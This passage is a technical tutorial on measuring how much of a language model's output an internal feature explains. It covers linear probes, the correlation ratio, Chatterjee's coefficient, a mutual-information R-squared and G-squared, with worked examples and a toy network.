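# How much of a model's behaviour an internal feature explains: generalised R-squared and linear probe scores

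## What it means for a feature to explain part of a model's behaviour

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Much of the work concerns language models, which take in a text and give a score to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers typically find that a network represents some property of its input, such as the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. They then want to know how much of the network's behaviour depends on that property. Researchers have measured this by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the network's internal values, by a share of "variance explained", and by the change in output when those internal values are edited. These numbers measure different things, and one can be high while another is close to zero.

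### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this list as a shared channel, where each component takes the current values as input and adds its output to them. The values at any layer are therefore the starting values plus the outputs of all earlier components. The activations, written H, are the vector of values at one chosen layer and position. In language models of modest size, H has between about 900 and 4,000 entries.

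A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or the year a book came out. Z stands for the feature's numerical value, if it has one, with 0 and 1 used for a yes-or-no property. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures in the activations that both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour tied to it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use it for any concept in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in the activations. The broader definition is better for asking how much a feature matters, because a definition that requires a causal effect settles part of the answer in advance. A feature doesn't have to lie along a single direction in the activations. The sentiment of film reviews does in some models,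 but the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept label from activations. Researchers collect activations on many inputs, attach the correct label to each, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries,

prediction = w·H + b,

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b. For a yes-or-no label, a further function squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

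The probe score measures how good these predictions are on the held-out data. The simplest score is accuracy, the fraction of labels predicted correctly, but it depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the subjects are singular, a probe that always predicts "singular" scores 90%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher output for a randomly chosen positive example than for a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For numerical labels, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the total variance of the label.

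A linear probe's accuracy depends a good deal on how the researcher defines the label. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the label was whether a stone was black or white, but 99% when it was whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A high probe score means that the label can be decoded from H, but it doesn't show that later layers use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses, and they count "the model uses P" among the claims that probing alone cannot support. They are almost as cautious about interpreting low scores, since the probe may have been too simple for the form in which the network holds the information.

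### One number for the behaviour

Behaviour has to become a number too before anyone can ask what share of it a feature accounts for. At the last position of a text, the model turns its final activations into one raw score, or logit, for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, set out the step: every token has its own learned vector, and the logit comes from multiplying that vector with the final activations. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The output variable, Y, is a single number computed from these scores, and a common choice is the difference between two logits. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", for instance,

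Y = logit("are") − logit("is")

is positive when the model favours the plural verb, and it grows with the strength of the preference.

This difference, Y, equals log P("are") − log P("is"), because softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the full derivation. Raw probabilities respond less evenly to changes in logits. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the examples, so a real shift in the scores would hardly have changed it. The study instead used the log-odds between four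 approving and four disapproving tokens. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures and chose an average logit difference over whole sets of animate and inanimate words, partly because the probability-based measures compressed the differences.

Y is the difference between two tokens' logits, so a component that raises both equally leaves Y unchanged, whatever else it does to the text. The share of Y's variance that a feature explains therefore applies only to the contrast between those two tokens, and doesn't support a claim about the model's behaviour as a whole.

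### The share that Z explains and the share that a model explains

Y varies across a set of prompts, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much. Z explains 30% of the variance in Y if the variance of Y among prompts with the same value of Z is, on average, 70% of its variance over all prompts. This average weights each value of Z by its probability. Lang (2025) explains this definition in *X explains Z% of the variance in Y*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

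The law of total variance makes this exact:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|Z)] + Var(E[Y|Z]).

E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". E[Var(Y|Z)] is the variance in Y that remains once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. Var(E[Y|Z]) is the variance of the averages of Y, one for each value of Z, and it is the part of Var(Y) that knowing Z removes. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives the share of the variance that Z explains, which statisticians call the correlation ratio.

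Suppose half of the prompts have a plural subject and the other half a singular one. Y averages 3 with a variance of 1.5 on the plural prompts, and −1 with a variance of 0.5 on the singular prompts. The variance remaining within the groups is therefore 1 on average. The two group averages lie 2 above and 2 below the overall mean, so their variance is 4. The total variance is 5, and grammatical number explains 80% of it.

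Nothing in this definition mentions a line, a curve or any other model of how Y depends on Z. In practice R-squared nearly always comes from a fitted model f, and Lang's complaint about the standard explanations is that they run the two together. The connection is short enough to write down. The expected squared error of any prediction f(Z) splits into

E[(Y − f(Z))²] = E[Var(Y|Z)] + E[(E[Y|Z] − f(Z))²].

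The R-squared of f is 1 minus its mean squared error divided by Var(Y). This equals the share of Var(Y) that Z explains, minus a penalty for the distance between f and the true group averages. The penalty is never negative, so the R-squared of any one model, if measured on enough data, is a lower bound on the share that Z explains. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, therefore define the non-parametric R-squared as the fit of E[Y|Z], the best possible model for predicting Y from Z.

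Lang gives the example of predicting the measured volume of a cube of water from the length of a side. A cubic curve explains almost all the variance in volume, while the best straight line leaves a good deal unexplained. A flat line at a badly chosen height predicts worse than the mean would, so its R-squared is negative. R-squared differs across the three fits even though the relationship between side and volume is the same.

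If every value of Z occurs only once in the data, each group average is just the single observation, so the remaining variance is zero and Z appears to explain everything. Estimating the share for Z itself therefore requires either an assumption about how smoothly Y changes with Z or repeated observations at the same Z. Lang gets repeated observations from twins. Identical twins share their genes, so the differences between their IQ scores measure the variance that genes don't explain, without fitting a model or measuring any genes. In 32 pairs separated early in life, genes explain about 79% of the variance in IQ, assuming that twins resemble the general population in their genes and in how their surroundings vary with their genes.

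The share also depends on which population supplies the data. Cosma Shalizi's *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) works through the straight-line case. With slope b, variance v in the predictor and variance s from everything else,

R² = b²v / (b²v + s).

If b and s are both 1, R-squared is 0.1 when v is 1/9, 0.5 when v is 1 and 0.9 when v is 9, even though the relationship stays the same. The choice of prompts can change R-squared in the same way. If only 1% of the prompts in the example above had plural subjects, the share for grammatical number would fall from 80% to about 24%, even though the network and its preferences would be unchanged.

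### Where the remaining variance comes from

In most applications of these formulas, the unexplained variance comes partly from unmeasured causes and partly from what statisticians treat as chance. Here, none of it comes from chance, because Y is a function of the logits, which are determined by the weights and the input. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because a decoder samples each token at random, but this happens after the model has computed the logits. Only the prompt varies, so any variance that Z does not explain comes from other features of the input, alone or in combination with Z. Someone who knew every relevant feature could in principle explain all of the variance.

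Hardware complicates this a little, because computers round their sums, the rounding depends on the order of addition, and a server that handles many requests together may change the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* nevertheless describes all the operations in a language model's forward pass, the computation from input to logits, as deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the remaining variation. They ran each text twice alone and then in a batch with others, recording the gap between the two highest logits each time. The repeat run never changed the top-ranked token. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a batch of 32 typically shifted the gap by 0.08 in the coarser of two 16-bit number formats and by 0.01 in the finer one. The larger shift corresponds to a variance of about 0.007, which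 is very small compared with that of a logit difference whose variance across prompts is 1 or more. Keeping the shape of the batch fixed removes this variation.

### "Explains" and "predicts"

In the comments under Lang's post, several readers objected to the word "explains". One imagined two variables, A and C, that correlate perfectly because B causes both. By the formula, A explains all of the variance in C, but in the ordinary sense it explains none of it, so the commenter preferred "variance predicted". Another noted that a positive cancer screening result predicts death within the next decade, but bribing the doctor to report a negative result would hardly help the patient live longer.

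*Of Variance Explained* had made the same complaint with real data. A smooth curve through the daily number of deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, with the date as its only predictor, has an R-squared of about a third, but it would be absurd to say that the date explains a third of the variation in deaths. A model with temperature and air pollution as predictors has an R-squared of 0.27 and sounds much more like an explanation, but nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two. Bob O'Hara's reply, *Of Variance Interpreted*, disputed that the phrase "variance explained" is wrong. But in interpretability it invites confusion, because researchers usually want the causal reading, while data are easy to get for the predictive one.

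A variable can predict much more of the variation in an outcome than it causes. Using data from Project STAR, an experiment with class sizes in American schools, Stratton and Thor find that class size predicts 8% of the variation in reading scores but causally accounts for 3%. Most of its predictive power comes from other factors correlated with class size.

### Probe score, observed share and interventional share

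For a feature inside a network, then, there are three quantities to keep apart.

| Quantity | What it relates | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | Activations H to the concept label Z | Fits a probe and tests it on held-out data |
| Observed share | The feature Z to the output variable Y | Records Z and Y over many prompts and leaves the network alone |
| Interventional share | The feature inside the network to Y | Changes the feature in H during a forward pass and measures what happens to Y |

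The probe score does not depend on Y. Two networks with identical activations at some layer would have identical probe scores there, even if their later layers differed. For this reason, both *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) test by intervention whether a network uses what a probe can decode.

The observed share involves Y, but it doesn't show what causes the variation in Y. If the plural subjects in a prompt set tend to come in longer sentences, grammatical number will predict some of the variance that sentence length produces. The observed share also doesn't show where in the network the influence occurs, because Z is a property of the input and the network may represent it in several places.

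An intervention can address both problems, but the researcher has to choose a layer, a position, and a replacement for the original value, such as a constant or the value from another prompt. Different choices can give different estimates of the share of behaviour that the feature explains.

### A toy network

A network small enough to solve by hand makes these differences easier to see. Its input supplies two independent features, Z and W, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Its activations are

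H = (Z, W, D),

where D is an exact copy of Z. Its output variable is

Y = √0.6·(Z² − 1)/√2 + √0.4·W.

The formula for Y uses the first two entries of H but not the third. Y is linear in W and quadratic in Z, so large values of Z, whether positive or negative, raise Y. Z² has mean 1 and variance 2, so (Z² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1. Because Z and W are independent, the variances of the two terms add, and Var(Y) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The constants were chosen to give this total, so that any amount of variance in Y is also a fraction of its total variance. The formula has no noise term, so Z and W determine Y exactly.

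Given the table, we can ask several questions about this network. How well does a linear probe recover Z from H? How much of the variance in Y does Z predict, and how much of that would a linear fit capture? How does Y change when we replace the first entry of H, or D, or both? D equals the first entry of H on every input, so we cannot distinguish the two using recorded activations and outputs, however many we collect.

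## Measures of explained variance that need no assumed function

In the toy network, Z accounts for more than half of the variance in the output, yet a straight-line fit captures none of it. The slope of the best line is proportional to the covariance of Z and Y,

Cov(Z, Y) = √0.3·E[Z³ − Z] + √0.4·E[ZW] = 0,

where √0.3 is √0.6/√2. Every term vanishes, because E[Z³] and E[Z] are both 0 for a standard normal variable and W is independent of Z. The best line is therefore flat, and linear R-squared is 0. A scatterplot would show the parabola at once, and a researcher could then fit a quadratic. That is practical for one feature but hardly for thousands of candidate features in a large network. Statisticians have proposed several scores that don't require anyone to name the shape of the curve first. The scores agree in simple cases, but they can disagree badly in others.

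### The correlation ratio

In the toy network, E[Y|Z] = √0.6·(Z² − 1)/√2, because W averages to zero whatever the value of Z. This has variance 0.6, and Var(Y) is 1, so the correlation ratio, Var(E[Y|Z])/Var(Y), is 0.6. (Some textbooks use the name for its square root.)

Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, prove that the ratio lies between 0 and 1, equals 0 exactly when the average of Y is the same at every value of Z, and equals 1 exactly when Z determines Y. They note that it is also called the "nonparametric coefficient of determination".

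Engineers know it as the first-order Sobol index. In their field, global sensitivity analysis, the aim is to find out which uncertain inputs of a computer model contribute most to the variation in its output. The usual assumption there is that the inputs are independent. Any output that depends on two independent inputs then splits into four uncorrelated parts,

Y = E[Y] + f(Z) + g(W) + k(Z, W),

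where f and g are the separate contributions of Z and W, and k is what remains, their interaction. The variances of the parts add up to Var(Y). In the toy network Z contributes 0.6, W contributes 0.4 and the interaction contributes nothing.

The interaction can also contribute all of the variance. Suppose the output were Y = ZW, so that the sign of Z determines whether W raises or lowers Y, much as a negation reverses the effect of a sentiment word. Then E[Y|Z] = Z·E[W] = 0 for every Z, and the same holds for W. Both correlation ratios are 0, although the two features fully determine Y. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini, 2026) mentions this as the main weakness of the index. A correlation ratio of 0 means only that the feature alone doesn't help to predict the average output.

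If the features are correlated, as features of natural text usually are, their shares no longer add up to the whole. Each correlation ratio is still a valid share of predicted variance, but the ratios for two features may count some of the same variation.

### Estimating the ratio from neighbouring prompts

For a feature with only a few possible values, a researcher can group the prompts by value, compute the average output in each group, and divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output. This ratio is too high when there are many groups relative to the number of prompts. If the feature Z and the output Y are unrelated, the expected ratio for k groups and n prompts is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is about 0.25 for 50 groups and 200 prompts.

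A continuous feature has no groups at all, since no two prompts have exactly the same value. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, get around this by treating each prompt's nearest neighbour as if it had the same Z. Their procedure is short:

1. Sort the prompts by Z.
2. Multiply each prompt's Y by the Y of the next prompt in the order. The last prompt's neighbour is the first one.
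3. Average these products and subtract the square of the average Y.
4. Divide by the variance of Y.

Take six prompts whose outputs, in order of increasing Z, are 5, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 4.

| Position in order of Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y of the next prompt | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

The average product is 46/6, or 7.67. The average of Y is 2.5, and its square is 6.25. The average of Y² is 55/6, or 9.17. The estimate is therefore

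(7.67 − 6.25) / (9.17 − 6.25) = 0.49.

If the six values of Z are evenly spaced, the linear R-squared is only 0.07, because the outputs fall and then rise.

The products work because two prompts with the same Z have the same expected output, E[Y|Z], while their other features vary independently. The expected product of their outputs is therefore E[Y|Z]². Averaging this over Z and subtracting E[Y]² gives Var(E[Y|Z]), the numerator of the correlation ratio. Real neighbours have slightly different values of Z, which introduces an error that shrinks as the prompts become denser. The argument also requires the prompts to be drawn independently, so it does not hold for a set of near-duplicates from one template.

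A little algebra turns the estimate into a form that is easier to interpret:

1 − (half the average squared gap between neighbouring outputs) / (variance of Y).

Small gaps between neighbours mean that Y changes smoothly with Z and has little variation from other sources. In small samples, however, the estimate can be far too low. If the six outputs were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, Z would determine Y completely, but the estimate would be only 0.14, because the last prompt's neighbour is the first and their outputs differ by 5. For n evenly spaced points on a straight line, the estimate is 1 − 6/(n + 1), so it reaches 0.99 with 600 prompts.

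Chhaibi and colleagues give a general formula for this error, which is always downward. In large samples the estimate centres on the true ratio minus Δ/(2Var(Y)), where Δ is the expected squared difference between the conditional averages of two neighbours. They prove that the estimate converges to the true ratio for any bounded output and any continuous Z, without assuming smoothness. The downward error is negligible beside the random error, which shrinks like 1/√n, only if the curve is not too jagged. Gamboa and colleagues had proved a similar result under stronger conditions, including an output that is twice differentiable in the feature.

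The older method in sensitivity analysis, Pick-Freeze, creates exact neighbours by running the model twice with the same Z and fresh draws of everything else. The covariance of the two outputs equals Var(E[Y|Z]). The method requires a way to construct such pairs, and another set of runs for each further feature. Gamboa and colleagues calculate that with 99 features and a budget of 1,000 runs, only 10 runs are left for each. The rank-based method uses the same set of runs for every feature, sorting it again each time, and it was also more accurate in their simulations.

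Sorting does not work for a feature with several numerical components, such as a position on a map. Gamboa and colleagues suggested ordering the points along the shortest tour through all of them. Chatterjee and colleagues instead multiply each Y by the average Y of its K nearest neighbours in the space of the feature. For one or two components, the upper bound on their estimate's error shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. For d components, with d at least three, it shrinks like n^(−1/d). At d = 10, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many prompts. The method is therefore useful for low-dimensional features, but the bound is too weak to be useful for a whole activation vector with 900 or more entries.

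### Chatterjee's coefficient

The rank-based estimator developed from a coefficient that Sourav Chatterjee (not the Chatterjee of the nearest-neighbour method) had introduced a little earlier. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) describes Pearson's correlation as a measure of linear dependence, Spearman's as a measure of monotone dependence, and Chatterjee's as a measure of functional dependence, meaning how close Y is to being a function of Z.

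Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, starts in the same way, by sorting the prompts by Z. Let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th output, with 1 for the smallest. If there are no ties,

ξₙ = 1 − 3·Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

In the example with six prompts, the ranks are 6, 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5. The gaps between neighbours are 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 9, so ξₙ = 1 − 27/35 = 0.23. This is low partly because the sample is tiny. The highest possible value is (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.57 for six prompts. A longer formula handles tied values and orders prompts with equal Z at random.

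The resemblance to the estimator of the correlation ratio is plain: one uses squared gaps between outputs and the other uses absolute gaps between ranks. What they converge to is also related. Pick a threshold t and replace Y by a yes-or-no variable, 1 if Y ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Z predicts some share of the variance of this new variable. With many prompts, ξₙ converges to

ξ = ∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t | Z)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t),

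where 1{Y ≥ t} is the yes-or-no variable and μ is the distribution of Y. In words, take the variance that Z predicts at each threshold, average it over thresholds drawn from the outputs themselves, and divide by the average total variance. Chatterjee proves that ξ is 0 only if Y and Z are independent and 1 only if Z determines Y. It is therefore above 0 in the case Y = ZW, where the correlation ratio is 0: large values of Z make extreme outputs likelier, even though they don't move the average.

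The numbers are not on the scale of R-squared, however. For two jointly normal variables the limit works out as

ξ = (3/π)·arcsin((1 + R²)/2) − 1/2,

so a linear relationship that explains 60% of the variance has a coefficient of only 0.39. Anyone who read 0.39 as "39% explained" would be wrong by a wide margin.

The coefficient also depends on which variable is predicted from which, as the correlation ratio does. Chatterjee applied it to Francis Galton's 1875 data on the diameters of sweet peas, which cover 700 pairs of mother and daughter plants. Their ordinary correlation is about 0.35. The coefficient is 0.11 for predicting the daughter from the mother, but 0.92 for predicting the mother from the daughter. The second value is high because each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter. For example, all 46 daughters at 13.77 had mothers at 15, and all 37 daughters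 at 13.92 had mothers at 17. Chatterjee attributes this to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. The same could happen with prompts built from a few templates, if each template fixes both the feature and a narrow range of outputs.

When a coefficient equals 1 for every function, its estimate from a finite sample can be far too low. If Y follows a curve that goes up and down ten thousand times over the range of Z, then Z determines Y and the true coefficient is 1, but a scatterplot of a few hundred prompts looks like noise. Neighbouring prompts sit on different swings of the curve and have unrelated outputs, so the estimate comes out near 0. *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (Bücher and Dette, 2024) shows that tests of independence based on the coefficient have only trivial power against certain alternatives of this kind, meaning that they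 do no better than guessing. The correlation ratio has the same problem. A researcher who uses either score need not assume a particular function, but has to assume that the function is smooth compared with the spacing of the data.

### R-squared as a likelihood ratio

Another way to generalise R-squared begins by rewriting it in terms of probability. Suppose a curve f predicts Y with normally distributed errors, and let s be the mean squared error. The likelihood of the data is the product of the probability densities that the model assigns to the observations. For normal errors, its largest value is (2πe·s)^(−n/2). The null model always predicts the average of Y, so its mean squared error is the total variance v, and its likelihood is (2πe·v)^(−n/2). The ratio of the null likelihood to that of the curve is therefore (s/v)^(n/2). Raising this to the power 2/n leaves s/v, the unexplained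 share of the variance, and so

R² = 1 − (L_null / L_curve)^(2/n).

Murrell, Murrell and Murrell (2016), in *Discovering General Multidimensional Associations*, take this form from earlier work by Cox and Snell, Magee, and Nagelkerke. They point out that the formula contains only two likelihoods, with no curve or squared errors. It therefore applies to any two models that assign densities to the data, whether or not the errors are normal.

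What remains is to choose the models. Murrell and colleagues want a score that is 0 exactly when the variables are independent. Their null model is therefore independence, with density p(z)p(y), and their alternative is the full joint density p(z, y). They call the result A:

A = 1 − ∏ [p(zᵢ)p(yᵢ) / p(zᵢ, yᵢ)]^(2/n),

with the product running over all n observations. Taking logarithms gives

A = 1 − exp(−2 · average of log[p(zᵢ, yᵢ) / (p(zᵢ)p(yᵢ))]).

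With many observations the average inside the brackets converges to its expected value, which is the definition of mutual information, I. Hence A converges to

1 − exp(−2I),

with I in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½·log(1 − ρ²), and A comes out as ρ², the ordinary R-squared. The idea is older than it looks. In 1957 Linfoot had proposed an "informational measure of correlation", which Rainio (2021), in *Different coefficients for studying dependence*, writes as √(1 − exp(−2I)). The limit of A is its square.

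### Estimating A

The true densities are unknown in practice, so Murrell and colleagues estimate them from the data. They replace each value with its rank, then centre a kernel, a small bell-shaped bump, on each observation. Adding up one-dimensional kernels along each axis gives estimates of p(z) and p(y), whose product is the null model. Adding up two-dimensional kernels gives an estimate of the joint density.

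The alternative model is a mixture of the two,

(1 − w)·(joint density) + w·(product of separate densities),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The mixture is there to keep the score from going negative. If the variables are independent, the two-dimensional estimate is noisier than the product and would often fit worse. With the mixture, the fitting procedure can set w to 1, the alternative becomes identical to the null model, and the score is exactly 0.

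A numerical search finds the values of w and the widths of the one-dimensional and two-dimensional bumps that maximise the likelihood. The density at each point is calculated from all the other points, a form of cross-validation, because if a point's own bump counted, ever narrower bumps would give an ever higher likelihood. The two likelihoods then go into the formula for A.

The estimates were slightly low in small samples of normally distributed data, where the true value is known, so the published software adds a correction. Computing time grows with the square of the number of observations. The variables can be vectors, but the estimates fall further below the expected value as the dimension rises, which Murrell and colleagues attribute to kernel density estimation. They wanted a score that gives similar values to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, but other statisticians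 have disputed this goal.

### How far A can be from a share of variance

A equals R-squared for normal data, but it can be lower or higher in other cases. Suppose that Y = f(Z) + noise, and that the noise is normal, independent of Z and has variance s. The mutual information is h(Y) − h(Y|Z), where h is the entropy of a continuous variable, the expected value of minus the logarithm of its density. Once Z is fixed, only the noise varies, so h(Y|Z) = ½·log(2πe·s). Of all distributions with a given variance, the normal one has the largest entropy, and so h(Y) is at most ½·log(2πe·Var(Y)). Subtracting gives

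I ≤ ½·log(Var(Y)/s), and therefore A ≤ 1 − s/Var(Y).

The right-hand side is the correlation ratio, so when the noise is independent and normal, A cannot exceed the share of variance that Z explains. It equals that share only if Y is normal. In the toy network, √0.4·W is the noise when Z is the feature of interest, and Z explains 0.6 of the variance. The squared term gives Y a long upper tail, so Y is not normal and the true value of A is less than 0.6.

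Murrell and colleagues explain the same effect in terms of the null models. Ordinary R-squared compares the curve with a normal distribution around a constant, which may describe Y poorly. The null model for A has the correct overall distribution of Y, whatever its shape, so the alternative model has less room to improve on it.

If W is the feature of interest, the bound no longer applies. W explains 40% of the variance, and the remaining variation comes from (Z² − 1), which is far from normal. Its values cluster near a lower limit, so its entropy is small for its variance. The quadratic term in Y has an entropy of 0.18 nats, compared with 1.16 for a normal variable with the same variance. The entropy of Y is at least 0.96 nats, the entropy of √0.4·W alone, because adding an independent variable cannot reduce it. The mutual information between W and Y is therefore at least 0.96 − 0.18 = 0.78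 nats, which makes A at least 0.78. The correlation ratio is higher for Z (0.6) than for W (0.4), but A is higher for W (at least 0.78) than for Z (at most 0.6). Both rankings are valid, because knowing W gives more information about Y but removes less of the squared error.

Yes-or-no features, which are common in interpretability, cause a different problem. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the feature, which is log 2 for an even split, so A is at most 1 − exp(−2·log 2) = 0.75, however cleanly the feature separates the outputs. In the earlier example with singular and plural subjects, grammatical number explained 80% of the variance, which is more than A can reach. If only 1% of the prompts have plural subjects, the maximum drops to about 0.11, although grammatical number still explains about 24% of the variance. Values of A for common and rare features therefore can't be compared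 without some adjustment.

A can also be far too high. Suppose Z and Y are continuous, and Z fixes Y exactly on 1% of the prompts but is unrelated to it on the rest. The joint distribution then puts 1% of its probability on a curve that has zero probability under the product of the separate distributions. The mutual information is therefore infinite and the true value of A is 1, while the correlation ratio could be about 0.01. Noise in the measurements would rule this out, but it is conceivable in a network whose output is a deterministic function of the input. Even then, rounding keeps the information finite, and the width of the kernels would keep the estimate of A well below 1.

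### G-squared

Wang, Jiang and Liu (2016), in *Generalized R-squared for detecting dependence*, begin with the same likelihood form of R-squared but stay closer to ordinary regression. They cut the range of Z into pieces and fit a separate straight line in each one, with its own slope, intercept and error variance. Let piece h contain nₕ of the n prompts and have residual variance sₕ. Putting the likelihoods into the formula for R-squared gives

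1 − (s₁^(n₁/n) · s₂^(n₂/n) · …) / v,

where v is again the total variance of Y. The product in the numerator is a geometric mean of the residual variances, weighted by the number of prompts in each piece. With one piece, the formula is ordinary R-squared. As the pieces become narrower and the data more plentiful, it approaches

G²(Y|Z) = 1 − exp(E[log Var(Y|Z)]) / Var(Y).

The correlation ratio, 1 − E[Var(Y|Z)]/Var(Y), differs from G-squared only in using the ordinary mean of the remaining variance instead of the geometric mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so G²(Y|Z) is never smaller than the correlation ratio. The two are equal when the remaining variance is the same at every Z, as in the toy network, where it is always 0.4 and both measures give 0.6 for Z.

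G-squared and the correlation ratio differ when the remaining variance changes with the feature. In the example of grammatical number, the remaining variance was 1.5 for plural subjects and 0.5 for singular ones, with a total variance of 5. G-squared is then 0.83, slightly above the 80% that the feature explains. The gap is much larger in the case Y = ZW. The variance of Y at a given Z is Z², and the geometric mean of Z² is 0.28, so G-squared is 0.72 while the correlation ratio is 0. This is because G-squared also counts how well Z predicts the variability of the output, even where Z doesn't help predict its average.

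The number and position of the breaks must be estimated from the data. Adding pieces always improves the fit, so Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ·log n from twice the log-likelihood ratio for every piece after the first. They usually set λ = 3. This matches the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for weighing a better fit against extra parameters, because each new piece adds three parameters: a slope, an intercept and a variance. They also require at least √n prompts in every piece. With 225 prompts, each piece needs at least 15 prompts, so there can be at most 15 pieces.

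Trying every possible set of breaks would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps. Dynamic programming takes only on the order of n², because it builds the answer from left to right and reuses earlier results. Suppose the algorithm has already recorded the best division of the first k prompts for every k below i. The best division of the first i prompts must consist of one of those, plus a single line through prompts k + 1 to i. For each allowed k, the algorithm adds the recorded score, the fit of the new line and the penalty, and it records the best total. Wang and colleagues also offer a second estimator, which averages over all allowed divisions instead of picking the best one.

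Both estimates provably converge to the true G-squared if, among other conditions, the conditional averages and variances change smoothly and the remaining variance stays above some positive minimum. The last condition matters for deterministic networks because if Z determines Y exactly on even a small fraction of prompts, the remaining variance there is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and G-squared equals 1.

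The published definition of G-squared takes the larger of G²(Y|Z) and G²(Z|Y), which makes it symmetric and suits it to detecting any dependence between two measurements. For measuring how well a feature Z explains an output Y, G²(Y|Z) alone is better, because the maximum may reflect how well Y predicts Z. Even the symmetric version can be 0 for dependent variables if all the conditional averages and variances are constant, but Wang and colleagues consider such cases rare in practice.

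### Rescaling the output

The share of variance a feature explains in the same network can depend on whether a researcher uses logit differences or probabilities. For example, four equally common prompts might include two with singular subjects and logit differences of −2 and 2, and two with plural subjects and differences of 6 and 10. The group averages are 0 and 8, their variance is 16, and the variance within each group is 4. Grammatical number therefore explains 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the variance in logit difference.

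The formula 1/(1 + exp(−Y)) converts each difference Y into the probability of "are" when the only choices are "are" and "is". The outputs become 0.12 and 0.88 for the singular prompts, and 0.998 and almost exactly 1 for the plural ones. Most of the variance is now within the singular group, so the correlation ratio falls to 0.46. But G-squared rises from 0.80 to above 0.99, because the tiny variance within the plural group brings the geometric mean close to zero.

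The value of A does not change. On either scale, the output determines whether the subject was singular or plural, so the mutual information is log 2 and A is 0.75. Any one-to-one transformation of either variable leaves mutual information unchanged. Strictly increasing transformations also leave Chatterjee's coefficient unchanged, because they preserve ranks. The kernel estimate of A also uses ranks, so these transformations don't change it either, apart from the random ordering of ties.

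This protection doesn't extend to the probability of "are" in the model's full vocabulary. That probability also depends on the logits of every other token, so it isn't a function of Y. Using it changes the output variable, and A may change too. Recording only which of the two words is more probable also changes the output variable. It discards how much more probable that word is, so A can only fall or stay the same.

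Transforming the feature is less of a concern, because any one-to-one relabelling of Z keeps the same prompts grouped together and so doesn't change the true correlation ratio. The rank-based estimate also stays the same if the relabelling preserves the order of the values. Otherwise the prompts have different neighbours, and the estimate may change.

Of these measures, only the correlation ratio is the share of the variance of Y that the feature predicts, with Y measured on the scale the researcher chose. Chatterjee's coefficient is also a share of variance, but of the yes-or-no variables made by comparing Y with thresholds. The measures A and G-squared have the form of an R-squared and agree with it in special cases.

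| Measure | Share of the variance of Y? | Zero exactly when | After an increasing, non-linear rescaling of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ratio | Yes | The average of Y is the same at every Z | Generally changes |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | No, a share for thresholded versions of Y | Y and Z are independent | Stays the same |
| A (large-sample limit) | Only in special cases, such as jointly normal variables | Y and Z are independent | Stays the same |
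| G²(Y\|Z) | Only if the remaining variance is the same at every Z | The average and variance of Y are the same at every Z | Generally changes |

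## Whether one score can treat all shapes of relationship alike

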